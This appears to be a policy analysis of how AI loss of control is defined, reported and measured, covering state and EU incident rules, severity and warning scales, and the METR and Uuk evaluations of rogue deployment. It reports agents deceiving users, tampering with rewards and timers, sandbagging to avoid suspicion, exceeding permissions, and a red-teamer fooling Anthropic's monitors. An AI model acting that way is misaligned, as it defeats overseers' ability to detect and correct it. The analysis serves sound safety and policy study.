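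Both legislatures had considered wider rules. In California, an amendment to SB 53 limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that result in harm, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. In New York, the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the law firm Willkie (2025). JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists a model's autonomous behaviour among the possible sources of that harm. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Booth reports that Alex Bores, who sponsored the original bill, said on X that OpenAI and others had lobbied for the weaker text.

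The change could delay warnings. Under the earlier New York rule, a developer might have had to report an agent that broke out of a test environment and reached a power company's network, even if nothing had gone wrong there yet. Under the present rule, the developer doesn't have to report it until someone gets hurt, unless the deception rule applies.

The EU's Code defines loss of control more broadly, but companies that sign it do not have to report an event just because it meets that definition. They report "serious incidents", which the Code classifies by type of damage. As a result, the three systems treat similar events differently.

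| Event involving a frontier model | EU Code of Practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| It copies its weights to an outside server and nobody is hurt | Report within 5 days | No report, unless the deception rule applies | No report, unless the deception rule applies |
| Loss of control leads to one death | Report within 10 days | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| The incident poses an imminent risk of death | No separate deadline | Tell a suitable authority within 24 hours | Tell a suitable authority within 24 hours |

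The reporting deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. The EU's deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the damage if an AI agent has hidden what it did.

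The event in the table's top row is close to what many people imagine when they hear that an AI system has escaped. California's law, which is meant to give the government early notice, would let a company keep such an event to itself. That seems a serious weakness. The state does receive some information, because large developers must send it a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

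### Too many events or none

Under a broad definition, people lose control of AI systems all the time. Suppose AI agents carry out ten million tasks a day and act against an explicit instruction in one of every hundred thousand. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, that would be 100 loss-of-control scenarios a day, nearly all of them trivial. A forecaster could still ask how fast the number is growing relative to the number of tasks, and how bad the worst cases are.

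Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions encourage false alarms, which make loss of control seem a remote and speculative threat. They would sort events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. But the danger of false alarms depends on what a definition is for. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems and collect data on how likely loss-of-control scenarios are. A tester can usefully record thousands of small acts of disobedience, but an emergency office would soon stop reading reports if it received one for each act.

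A narrow definition also can't be applied with confidence on the day an agent escapes, because whether there is a clear path to regaining control depends on what happens later. The developer might cancel the agent's passwords and ask a hosting company to shut down its servers. If that works, the escape was never loss of control in the narrow sense. If copies turn up on other servers, the developer tries something else. Investigators could say with confidence that control was lost only after many such attempts had failed, and by then it might be too late to do much about it.

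The narrow definition excludes every incident that people manage to contain, so the count under it stays at zero until the first one they cannot contain. The Singapore Consensus judges current capabilities insufficient to allow a loss of control, based on evidence about what AI systems can do. The absence of past cases adds little support to that judgement, because the count would be zero whether such an event was remote or one failed containment away.

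Emergency planners need an earlier trigger. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. They found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response, and they want governments, developers and others to agree on one definition of loss of control and a set of criteria for detecting it. A year later, the Singapore Consensus still called for research to define clear and workable red lines.

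Company thresholds could fill part of this gap, since a developer can test a model's abilities before anything has gone wrong. California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk, but lets them set the thresholds themselves. If they make a material change, they must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. According to the Singapore Consensus, some companies have recently revised their frameworks when a model crossed an earlier threshold or when new rules took effect. A forecast that a model will cross a company's loss-of-control threshold should therefore name the version of the framework, because the company could otherwise change the forecast's outcome by revising the threshold.

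The rules based on injury are easier to apply than the broad or narrow definitions, because a hospital or coroner can usually establish that somebody was hurt. But they make the number of incidents counted depend on luck. If an agent ignores an order to stop a warehouse robot, the incident may be reportable when a worker is in the way but not when the aisle is empty, although the failure of control is the same. The rules also work poorly for passive loss of control, which may involve no accident.

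The states' annual reports will at least give forecasters some official data. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, combined information each year from 2027 on the incidents it has reviewed, and New York's regulator must do the same from 2028. The individual incident reports are exempt from both states' public records laws. If the offices break their figures down by type, forecasters could predict how many losses of control California will list for 2028. A count of zero would mean that no developer had reported an injury, but agents might still have escaped.

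## Scales for severity and warning signs

A count of incidents gives each one the same weight. California's total would rise by one whether an AI agent outside its developer's control broke one worker's arm or killed ten thousand people. Two groups have proposed finer scales. Stix and colleagues grade events by the damage they do, while the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, grades the warning signs that might come before any damage. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) calls loss of control a matter of degree and describes the two scales as following a similar logic. The resemblance is fairly superficial, because an event can rank high on one scale and not appear on the other.

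### From 130 works to 12 scenarios

The damage scale comes from Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). To find out what researchers have in mind when they describe loss of control in detail, Stix and colleagues put their 130 works through three filters. The first counted a passage as a scenario only if it explained how the outcome came about, either as a story or as a detailed argument. The second kept the 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four definitions: those in the EU's Code of Practice, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the 2025 International AI Safety Report and the original Singapore Consensus. The third kept the 12 scenarios whose outcomes were concrete enough for Stix and colleagues to estimate their cost. These 12 come from only eight works.

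They wanted to grade the scenarios by two properties, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping both the AI system and whatever it has already set off. For example, a pandemic that an AI system started could continue long after someone switched the system off.

Stix and colleagues used economic cost as a stand-in for both properties, because disasters that hurt more people usually cost more, and so do blackouts and recessions that last longer. Where they could, they matched a scenario to a real disaster. In one scenario, an AI security system locks administrators out of critical American computer systems, severely slowing hospitals and ports. They compared this to a hurricane. Hurricane Maria cost Puerto Rico about 87% of its annual output in 2017, and the same share of US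 output would be $25.4 trillion. A similar calculation from Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York and New Jersey, gave $1.28 trillion. They averaged the two to get $13.3 trillion, but the figures differ by a factor of about twenty, so the average is a guess at the order of magnitude.

They then converted each cost into a score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The logarithm is the power of ten that equals the cost, so it is 3 for $1,000 and 6 for $1 million. The logarithm of 5.5 × 10¹⁴, or $550 trillion, is about 14.74. That amount is slightly more than their estimate of the cost of human extinction. An event that costs $1 scores 0, and one that costs $550 trillion scores 100.

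The logarithm of 1.4 billion is about 9.15, so an event that costs $1.4 billion scores about 62 (100 × 9.15 / 14.74). For $30 billion, the logarithm is about 10.48 and the score is about 71. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points, whether from $10 to $100 or from $10 trillion to $100 trillion.

The formula gives these scores for the 12 scenarios:

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Score | Grade |
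|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 | Strict |
| An AI system releases a virus that kills over two billion people | $120 trillion | 96 | Bounded |
| People have to shut down an economy of AI-run companies they depend on | $16.7 trillion | 90 | Bounded |
| An AI system helps terrorists release biological weapons worldwide | $14.4 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| A security system locks out its administrators across the United States | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
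| AI-directed forces clash in Southeast Asia | $5.5 trillion | 86 | Bounded |
| AI systems that manage power grids cause months of blackouts | $2.3 trillion | 84 | Bounded |
| An email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | 66 | Bounded |
| An AI system copies itself and steals billions of dollars | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |

The lowest grade, Deviation, covers events that score below 62, which cause some harm or inconvenience but are easy to contain. Stix and colleagues give the example of Operator, an OpenAI agent that bought something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option. They don't count Deviation as loss of control. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, with extinction as the main case. Stix and colleagues found no published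 dollar figure for an existential catastrophe, so they drew the upper boundary only as an illustration.

All 12 scored scenarios are above 62, and the paper infers that researchers do not mean small events when they talk about loss of control. The inference is weak. The paper selected works about the consequences of future AI progress, and people who write at length about that subject tend to pick disasters. The other 28 scenarios have no score, so nobody knows where they would fall.

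The cheapest scenario in the full list, the $3 billion theft, is also only about twice the lower boundary. The note that explains the formula gives the lowest cost on the graph as $30 billion, about 20 times the boundary. The email scenario is also fairly close to the boundary. Stix and colleagues assumed that the assistant would give an anxiety disorder to one more American adult in every hundred, at a medical cost of $2,305 each per year. If they had assumed one in five hundred, the cost would have been about $1.3 billion a year and the scenario would have been a Deviation.

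### What the damage scale leaves out

The graph's axes are severity and persistence, but Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both because the original scenarios rarely give much detail about persistence. Every point therefore lies on the diagonal. Stix and colleagues consider the two properties close to equivalent for these 12 scenarios, which may be true, but the graph can't provide evidence for it.

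Severity and persistence do not always occur together. Suppose a trading program destroys $1 trillion of value in ten minutes and stops when the exchange halts trading. The incident is severe but hardly persistent. Suppose instead that an agent copies itself to thousands of rented servers and does nothing else. Stopping it would be very hard, though it has harmed almost nobody so far. A government would prepare for the first with automatic trading halts and for the second with a way to find and shut down servers in other countries. The classification in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* can distinguish such cases because it grades difficulty of recovery separately from severity.

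Extinction makes up a third of the sample, partly because its cost is easy to estimate. Estimating the cost of a blackout requires assumptions about how many homes lose power and for how long, whereas extinction affects everyone permanently. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that this may distort the results. For the cost of extinction, they averaged the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, and an older estimate of $600 trillion that values each life at $50,000.

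That price per life affects the whole scale. At $50,000 a life, an event would have to kill 28,000 people for the deaths alone to move it out of Deviation. At $5 million a life, 280 deaths would be enough, and the extinction of eight billion people would score 113 on a scale meant to stop at 100. The logarithm also compresses differences at the top of the scale. The virus that kills over two billion people scores only six or seven points more than the biological attack, which Stix and colleagues costed as another COVID-19, and both count as Bounded.

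The boundary at 62 has a similar problem. It comes from *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), in which the US Department of Homeland Security listed the kinds of event that could test the whole country's preparedness. The department counted a cyberattack on data only if it caused at least $1 billion in losses, which Stix and colleagues adjusted for inflation to $1.4 billion. This was the highest economic threshold on the list. The threshold for earthquakes, floods and wildfires was only $100 million, which would score 54. A cyberattack on physical infrastructure counted if it caused either $100 million in losses or a single death.

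Suppose an AI agent hacks a water plant, kills 20 people and does $50 million of damage. The department would have counted this as a national-level event, but on Stix and colleagues' scale it would be a Deviation, which they describe as a small degree of harm or inconvenience. The department had refused to put a dollar value on deaths. It reported six kinds of harm, including social displacement and psychological distress, and judged that combining them into one number was not feasible. Stix and colleagues took a threshold from the department's assessment and used it for the kind of calculation the department had declined to make.

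They acknowledge that cost may not be the perfect measure and suggest alternatives based on health or wellbeing. These would account for deaths better, but they might not help with the scenario that fits the scale worst, in which people lose their influence over society but suffer no obvious damage. If AI systems ran the economy well and nobody could overrule them, output might rise. The cost would then be zero, and the formula uses the logarithm of the cost, which is undefined at zero.

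Stix and colleagues left disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain, but two of their four extinction scenarios began as arguments about disempowerment. The philosopher Leonard Dung wrote about any condition in which humanity permanently cannot determine its own future, and considered extinction the most likely form. Joseph Carlsmith called extinction one salient route to disempowering people. Stix and colleagues treated both scenarios as extinction. This is understandable, since they needed a number, but as a result their graph shows four points for extinction and none for a future in which people survive without any say over it.

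### Seven warning signs

Stix and colleagues suggest that some Deviations may be early warnings of something worse, but their scale can't identify which ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's scale is meant to do that. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies to AI a method that US intelligence analysts used during the Cold War, when they watched for signs that usually come before an attack, such as a build-up of military equipment. It distinguishes an indicator, a behaviour to watch for, from an indication, a documented case of that behaviour. In the military version, fuel trucks gathering near a border would be an indicator, and a photograph of forty fuel trucks there would be an indication.

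They propose seven indicators:

| Indicator | What the AI system does | What an observer might find |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursues misaligned goals while appearing aligned | Gaps in its recorded reasoning, or invented justifications |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable people or poorly supervised settings | Good behaviour with most users and manipulative behaviour with a few |
| Deception | Systematically causes people to believe false things | Different answers in tests and in real use |
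| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | Hidden errors, or a return to old habits after a safety update |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains tools, permissions or human help that it is not supposed to have | Unexpected network connections or requests for permission |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training | Success in training and failure in new situations |
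| Model and behaviour drift | Becomes less aligned over time as people use it | Unlogged changes to the model, or declining truthfulness |

The agent that ignored the coin and ran to its old location is an example of goal misgeneralisation. Manipulation can be the hardest behaviour to find by sampling. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a set of experiments in which models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate vulnerable users, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. The models behaved appropriately with everyone else, so a tester who tried one with a few dozen ordinary users would probably have noticed nothing.

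The seven indicators came out of four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts between April and October 2025, along with interviews and two simulated crises. They are informed opinion and have not been tested against real cases. Military analysts could compare their list with past wars and drop the signs that had predicted nothing, but there has been no large-scale loss of control of AI to compare with. Some entries are also very broad. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure code from AI coding assistants as goal misgeneralisation, and cite a study that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. Without the rate for similar code written by people, it is hard to see the 12% as a sign that people are losing control.

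### Warning levels from 0 to 5

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use the indications to set a warning level similar to those the UK uses for terrorism threats. Their scale has five levels above a baseline of zero.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same indicator |
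| 3, high | Consistent patterns across many deployments, two or more indicators in one system, or incidents that become more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that can act outside their limits and undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms and corrective measures fail and there is harm on a large scale, or a system has pursued misaligned goals by itself with cascading effects |

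The most important boundary is between levels 3 and 4. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that it depends on whether people could, in theory, still reverse the situation. At level 3 they can intervene and correct the course, but at level 4 they may start to lose that ability, because systems may be hiding what they do and working against the safety mechanisms. The original publication states more firmly that above this threshold people cannot restore systems to a safe state "without destructive measures". Wiping a hospital's servers to remove an agent would presumably be such a measure.

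None of the criteria for level 4 measures reversibility. An observer could confirm that incidents were widespread, that a system had concealed its actions and that somebody had suffered harm, but still not know whether an operator could stop the systems and restore service. The unannounced drill at the dental software firm would test this more directly than incident reports would.

An incident's level can depend heavily on how the criteria are interpreted, as with the coding agent that deleted a live database in 2025. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the agent then created over 4,000 fake user records and falsely said that the user could not restore the earlier version. They call the event isolated and quickly contained, which suggests level 2. But they also count three indicators in it: deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming. That meets one criterion for level 4, and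 the false records and lost data arguably meet two more. If all the criteria in that group have to apply, the deletion was not level 4, because such incidents were not widespread. If any one is enough, the world reached level 4 in 2025 because of an event that people easily reversed. The published wording allows both readings, though requiring all the criteria is much more sensible.

The three indicators all describe the same act of covering up a mistake, so they are not independent evidence. Outside observers can't easily tell whether the agent covered up the mistake to avoid correction or filled the database with plausible records because its training had rewarded work that looked finished. Only the first explanation clearly involves self-preservation.

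Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, but they say all seven indicators have appeared across experiments, academic research and real use, which rules out levels 0 and 1. On the plainest reading of their criteria, the deletion alone reaches level 3, since two indicators in one system are enough. That was already true when they published the scale in February 2026.

It is less clear how the level could come down. The criteria set no period for counting incidents and no number for "multiple" or "widespread". A forecaster would have to supply both, for instance by asking how many documented cases of one indicator there will be per million tasks in 2028.

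### What each scale would tell a government before harm

Suppose researchers catch a new coding agent falsifying its results in a laboratory. Nobody loses money, so the event has no score on the damage scale, but it is a level 1 indication on the warning scale. A few months later, the same agent hides a fault at one company and causes $200,000 of damage, which scores 36, a Deviation, and raises the warning level to 2. The pattern then appears at forty companies, at a total cost of $50 million. The score rises to 52, which is still a Deviation, but the warning level is now 3. The agent then disables monitoring at thousands of companies, and the damage reaches $2 billion. Stix and colleagues would call it loss of control only at this point, when the score is 63. With the warning scale, the government would have had three earlier chances to act.

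The damage scale can still help with planning before any of this happens. By Stix and colleagues' estimates, the grid failure would cost about 750 times as much as the $3 billion theft. That is a good reason to examine power companies' use of AI first, but not a sufficient one, because they give no probabilities. If the theft were a thousand times more likely, it would have the higher expected cost. They also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause such a disaster. A country could enter that state without any damage, and so without a score on the scale. Following their advice to limit where AI systems work, what they can reach and what they may do therefore doesn't require the scale.

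The warning scale is meant to show policymakers when to pause and intervene. It doesn't yet include specific countermeasures, which the Institute left to later publications. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by level 4 the systems may already be in wide use, and that AI may act too fast for people to contain it after they detect a problem. A government that uses the levels should therefore plan to act no later than level 3.

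The level also depends on how hard people look. Several studies that find the same indicator are enough for level 2, so a government could raise the level by funding more research. AI systems that hid their behaviour successfully would lower it. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated. A low level could therefore mean that AI systems are behaving well or that they recognise the tests, and a government would need evidence from real use to tell which.

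Some disasters might come without warning. Stix and colleagues point out that an ordinary malfunction could cause a catastrophe even in an AI system without misaligned goals. For example, a program that balances a power grid might misread a unit of measurement and black out half a continent. Because the program would not have schemed, lied or resisted shutdown, the warning level might still be at 1 when the blackout began.

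Passive loss of control is the largest gap in both scales. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect AI systems to accumulate influence gradually, and they distinguish losing control *of* AI from losing control *to* AI, where people give up their own power to decide. But all seven indicators describe the behavior of AI systems. The employer that cut its travel department has no misbehaving agent to report and no damage to count. In 2011, the Department of Homeland Security similarly counted only events with a distinct beginning and end, and left long-term trends to future assessments. To detect passive loss of control, a government would need something like the reliance drills some researchers have proposed.

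## Tests of whether AI agents could escape control

The Institute for Security and Technology's warning scale counts studies without grading their quality. In 2026 two groups looked more closely at whether AI agents could escape. Uuk and colleagues graded published tests of the abilities and tendencies an AI system would need to escape control, and found the evidence weak. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied four AI companies and concluded that agents working inside them could plausibly have started a small unauthorized operation. Both conclusions can be right because they concern different models and different kinds of escape.

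### Three ways a test can mislead

Uuk and colleagues took eight properties from published arguments about how an AI system might seek power and resist correction. One is situational awareness, a model's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is in a test. They excluded passive loss of control. They then picked 19 studies from 2024 and 2025 that had each tested at least one of the properties. Some studies tested several, for a total of 25 study-property pairs.

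They graded each pairing on three kinds of validity, using a framework that Salaudeen and others published in 2025.

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it claims to measure. If a model correctly identifies a question as part of a safety test, it may understand its situation, or it may have seen the question in its training data. Uuk and colleagues raise this problem about a study by Needham and others (2025), which reported that models often know when they are being evaluated. All three raters gave that study the lowest mark for construct validity.

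A test has content validity if it covers every important part of the property it is meant to measure. To replicate by itself, an AI system would have to copy its weights to an outside server, pay for computing power there, set itself up and avoid detection. A test of copying alone would leave out most of the difficulty.

A test has external validity if its result would hold outside the test. A model that blackmails an executive at a fictional company might not do so at a real one, and it might behave better or worse if it recognised that the company was fictional. None of the 25 pairings got the top mark for external validity.

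Three of the authors graded every pairing independently. They marked each kind of validity "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority mark was used. If any of the three resulting marks is "insufficient", the study's evidence is "speculative". If none is "insufficient" and at least two are "reasonable", the evidence makes the property "highly plausible", or "highly implausible" if the study found against it. Any other combination makes the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible".

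These labels describe how good the evidence is and which way it points. They are not probabilities, so a property that every AI system had would still get the label "weakly plausible" if nobody had tested for it well.

### One study through the scoring

Phuong and others (2025) tested leading models for situational awareness and found that they mostly failed. For both construct validity and content validity, two raters marked the study "reasonable" and one marked it "caution". All three chose "caution" for external validity because the test environment was constrained. Based on the two "reasonable" marks and the negative finding, situational awareness was graded "highly implausible", the strongest grade any of the 25 pairings received.

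The grade depended on single votes. If one rater in either majority had chosen "caution" instead, the study would have dropped to "weakly implausible".

Uuk and colleagues then combined this study with the five others on situational awareness. Of those five, two found weak evidence against the property, two found weak evidence for it, and one was speculative. Under the rules, a property cannot be "highly implausible" if there is weak evidence in its favour, so the verdict was "weakly implausible". It could arguably have been "speculative", because the rules also prescribe that label when the numbers of studies for and against are roughly equal, and here there were three against and two for.

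The same paper also tested whether models could act stealthily. The raters scored that part separately, as evidence about strategic deception, and rated it "weakly implausible". It was the only one of seven pairings on deception that counted against the property.

### The verdicts

The last column of the table gives the range of verdicts that Uuk and colleagues thought stricter or more generous raters might have reached.

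| Property | Pairings for and against | Verdict | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: planning and acting without step-by-step direction | 3 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
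| Persuasion | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking: exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's work | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
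| Strategic deception | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

Denison and others (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some of the models then rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in less than 1% of trials, but further training did not eliminate the behavior. It is unclear whether models would learn it without such an unusual course of training.

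Lynch and others (2025) put 16 models in crisis scenarios where they faced shutdown, and some took harmful steps to prevent it. But the experimenters designed the scenarios so that a harmful step was the only way for the model to keep pursuing its goal, and some models justified the step as being for the good of the organisation. It is therefore hard to tell whether the models were trying to preserve themselves or to solve the problem they were given.

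Pan and others (2025) reported that AI systems had copied themselves. Black and others (2025) tested the skills needed for self-replication and judged that models were not yet capable enough. Neither team showed a model obtaining resources, avoiding detection and keeping itself running without human help.

Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, a verdict that describes the general state of the evidence. They did not calculate it from the eight other verdicts, because nobody has a tested account of how the properties combine.

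The grading left little room for any other result. About 79% of the marks were "caution". No study got "reasonable" for external validity and only one, by Phuong and others, got it for content validity, so no other study could reach a "highly" grade. The three raters all agreed on 45 of the 75 marks and gave three different marks on only one, but people who usually choose the middle option will often agree by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure that corrects for this, was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Another measure, designed for lopsided ratings, gave 0.67. The raters had also seen AI-generated lists of possible flaws, which may have brought their marks closer together.

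Uuk and colleagues preferred influential studies, and studies that find nothing seldom become influential, so their selection probably favoured positive findings. Even so, the evidence is weak. They attribute the weakness to immature tests and state that they do not conclude that the risk is low.

The review is also out of date in one important way. It appeared in October 2026 but covers models released up to mid-2025, and AI agents can now carry out far longer tasks. Its verdict on situational awareness is probably the most outdated. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a more recent case in which a model obtained the answer key for its task and deliberately made its own answer worse. The model wrote in its reasoning that a perfect score might make the human operator suspicious. One case doesn't show how common such reasoning is, but this one is hard to explain if the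 model had no grasp of its circumstances.

### Assessing a company instead of a model

Tests of a model's properties do not cover the permissions people give it. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to periodically assess the risk of loss of control at each AI company as a whole. Until then, evaluators had mostly tested one model at a time, around its release. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, or never release it.

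The result was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The companies also provided confidential information about how they used and monitored AI agents.

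METR looked for the conditions that would allow a rogue deployment, which it defines as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up a program. The agent starts five more agents on the company's servers, gives them work that nobody requested, and keeps them running after the engineer goes home. This would be a rogue deployment, and the company would have lost control of a small part of its operations, even though the model's weights never left its servers.

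METR arranged its evidence in the way a detective might, under means, motive and opportunity.

#### Means

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent's actions. METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, with the challenges ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight.

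80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast on AI risk, reports that one model received $5,000 and four days of internet access, with instructions to make as much money as possible. It earned nothing in four attempts.

In a more direct test of escape, a METR researcher wrote down 16 strategies that would get past Anthropic's monitoring and 16 that would not. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. An agent that can't recognise a good strategy is unlikely to think of one, though the test was small and covered only one company's defences.

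#### Motive

The most likely motive was to finish the task, or to appear to finish it. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits for this reason. On one programming task that METR had made very hard, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts, according to figures quoted by 80,000 Hours. An agent told to make a program run faster tampered with the timer instead.

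Agents cheat much less often in ordinary work, because they cheat most when a task is very hard or impossible. Newer models do not reliably cheat less than older ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing an impossible programming task in 29% of trials, compared with 7% for the model before it.

One case shows how this could lead to a rogue deployment. Opus 4.6 had instructions to use a particular account to reach an older OpenAI model, but the account had run out of credit. It reasoned that the scoring program would check only the answers, so it searched the internet for a free model and used that. Agents often work within a limit on computing power, and an agent about to reach its limit has a reason to take more.

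METR rated such incidents on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its permission and how much it did to avoid detection. Some were egregious on these scales, but outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This affects what kind of rogue deployment to expect, because an agent that seeks more processors to finish a short task has little reason to keep them afterwards or hide them for months.

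#### Opportunity

Employees often let agents act with the employees' permissions, so an agent may be able to start any job its user could, including some outside the monitoring system. But according to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to model weights, so an agent with one employee's permissions could not get access alone.

To test the monitoring, the METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misaligned model. He disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Anthropic fixed the weaknesses as he reported them, but he suspected that between 5 and 20 basic ones remained. Anthropic was the only one of the four companies to let METR do this, so the test is not evidence that its defences were worse than the others'.

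Nobody could read Rein's thoughts, which gave him an advantage over an AI agent. The models METR studied had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and a monitor can read that reasoning. METR concluded that the monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had covered his notes and brainstorming.

This safeguard depends on how current models are built and trained. METR judged that the architecture of each company's best model prevented it from reasoning through many successive steps without writing them down. The companies said they had not intentionally trained the written reasoning to look legible. If a company changed either the architecture or the training, a monitor that reads the reasoning might detect much less.

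### How much effort a rogue deployment would survive

METR's most useful idea for forecasting is robustness, meaning how much effort by the company to stop it a rogue deployment could withstand. Robustness is close to what Stix and colleagues call persistence, but it specifies who is trying to stop the agents and how hard.

| What the company does | Could a rogue deployment survive, in February and March 2026? |
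|---|---|
| Ordinary oversight, with no particular suspicion | Plausibly, if it was small |
| Active investigation | Not at a significant scale |
| High-priority effort to shut it down | No |

"Small" probably means very small, because the gap Rein found at Anthropic would have provided enough computing power for roughly one copy of a leading model.

AI agents operating outside human control would find it much harder to stay hidden than to start. They would have to keep their access working, start replacements and coordinate with them without leaving a trace in the company's computing bills or network records. One inconsistency could start an investigation, and their explanation would then have to match every log. The agents METR tested made obvious mistakes when trying to hide. Some disguised their commands in ways that made them more conspicuous, and others gave justifications that failed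 when checked.

Rein thought that Anthropic's monitoring might well miss any single rogue action, but that a misaligned model would need to take so many that the company would catch it within days, or weeks at most. In the meantime, the model might plant weaknesses that made later sabotage easier, but the company could find and reverse most of them afterwards.

The ladder has a weak point between its first and second rows, because a company has to suspect something before it investigates. A deployment too small to arouse suspicion could last a long time without being robust. It would not count as loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's definition, since the company could easily end it once it knew, but it might count under the EU's wording for as long as nobody noticed.

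### What METR could not say, and what has happened since

The four companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could leave the exercise without any announcement until they approved the release of their confidential information. A company that disliked its results could therefore have dropped out without readers knowing. Companies could also remove confidential details, and METR disclosed these removals only where it thought the details were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, partly to stay on good terms with them. METR says it stands by its conclusions, and that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

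Nearly nine months have passed since the assessment ended. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, so by its own account the reassuring part of its conclusion was the most likely to become outdated. It tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026, but apparently had not published a second industry-wide report by early December.

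METR has published narrower work on Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. The next month, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which addresses the separate question of how far AI speeds up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the greater access outside evaluators have gained since the spring doesn't necessarily let the public check more.

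### Why one result is weak evidence and the other a present possibility

The two assessments use "plausible" differently. When Uuk and colleagues call a property weakly plausible, they are grading the studies. METR is judging what could have happened at four companies in a particular month when it says that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity for a small rogue deployment. Neither assessment gives a probability that such a deployment would happen.

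The events are also different. Uuk and colleagues are concerned with an AI system that seeks power and resists correction, perhaps irreversibly. For a minimal rogue deployment, an agent needs only an employee's permissions, a gap in the monitoring and a task it can't finish honestly. It doesn't need a lasting wish to survive. An AI system could therefore meet METR's conditions and still fail nearly all the tests in the review.

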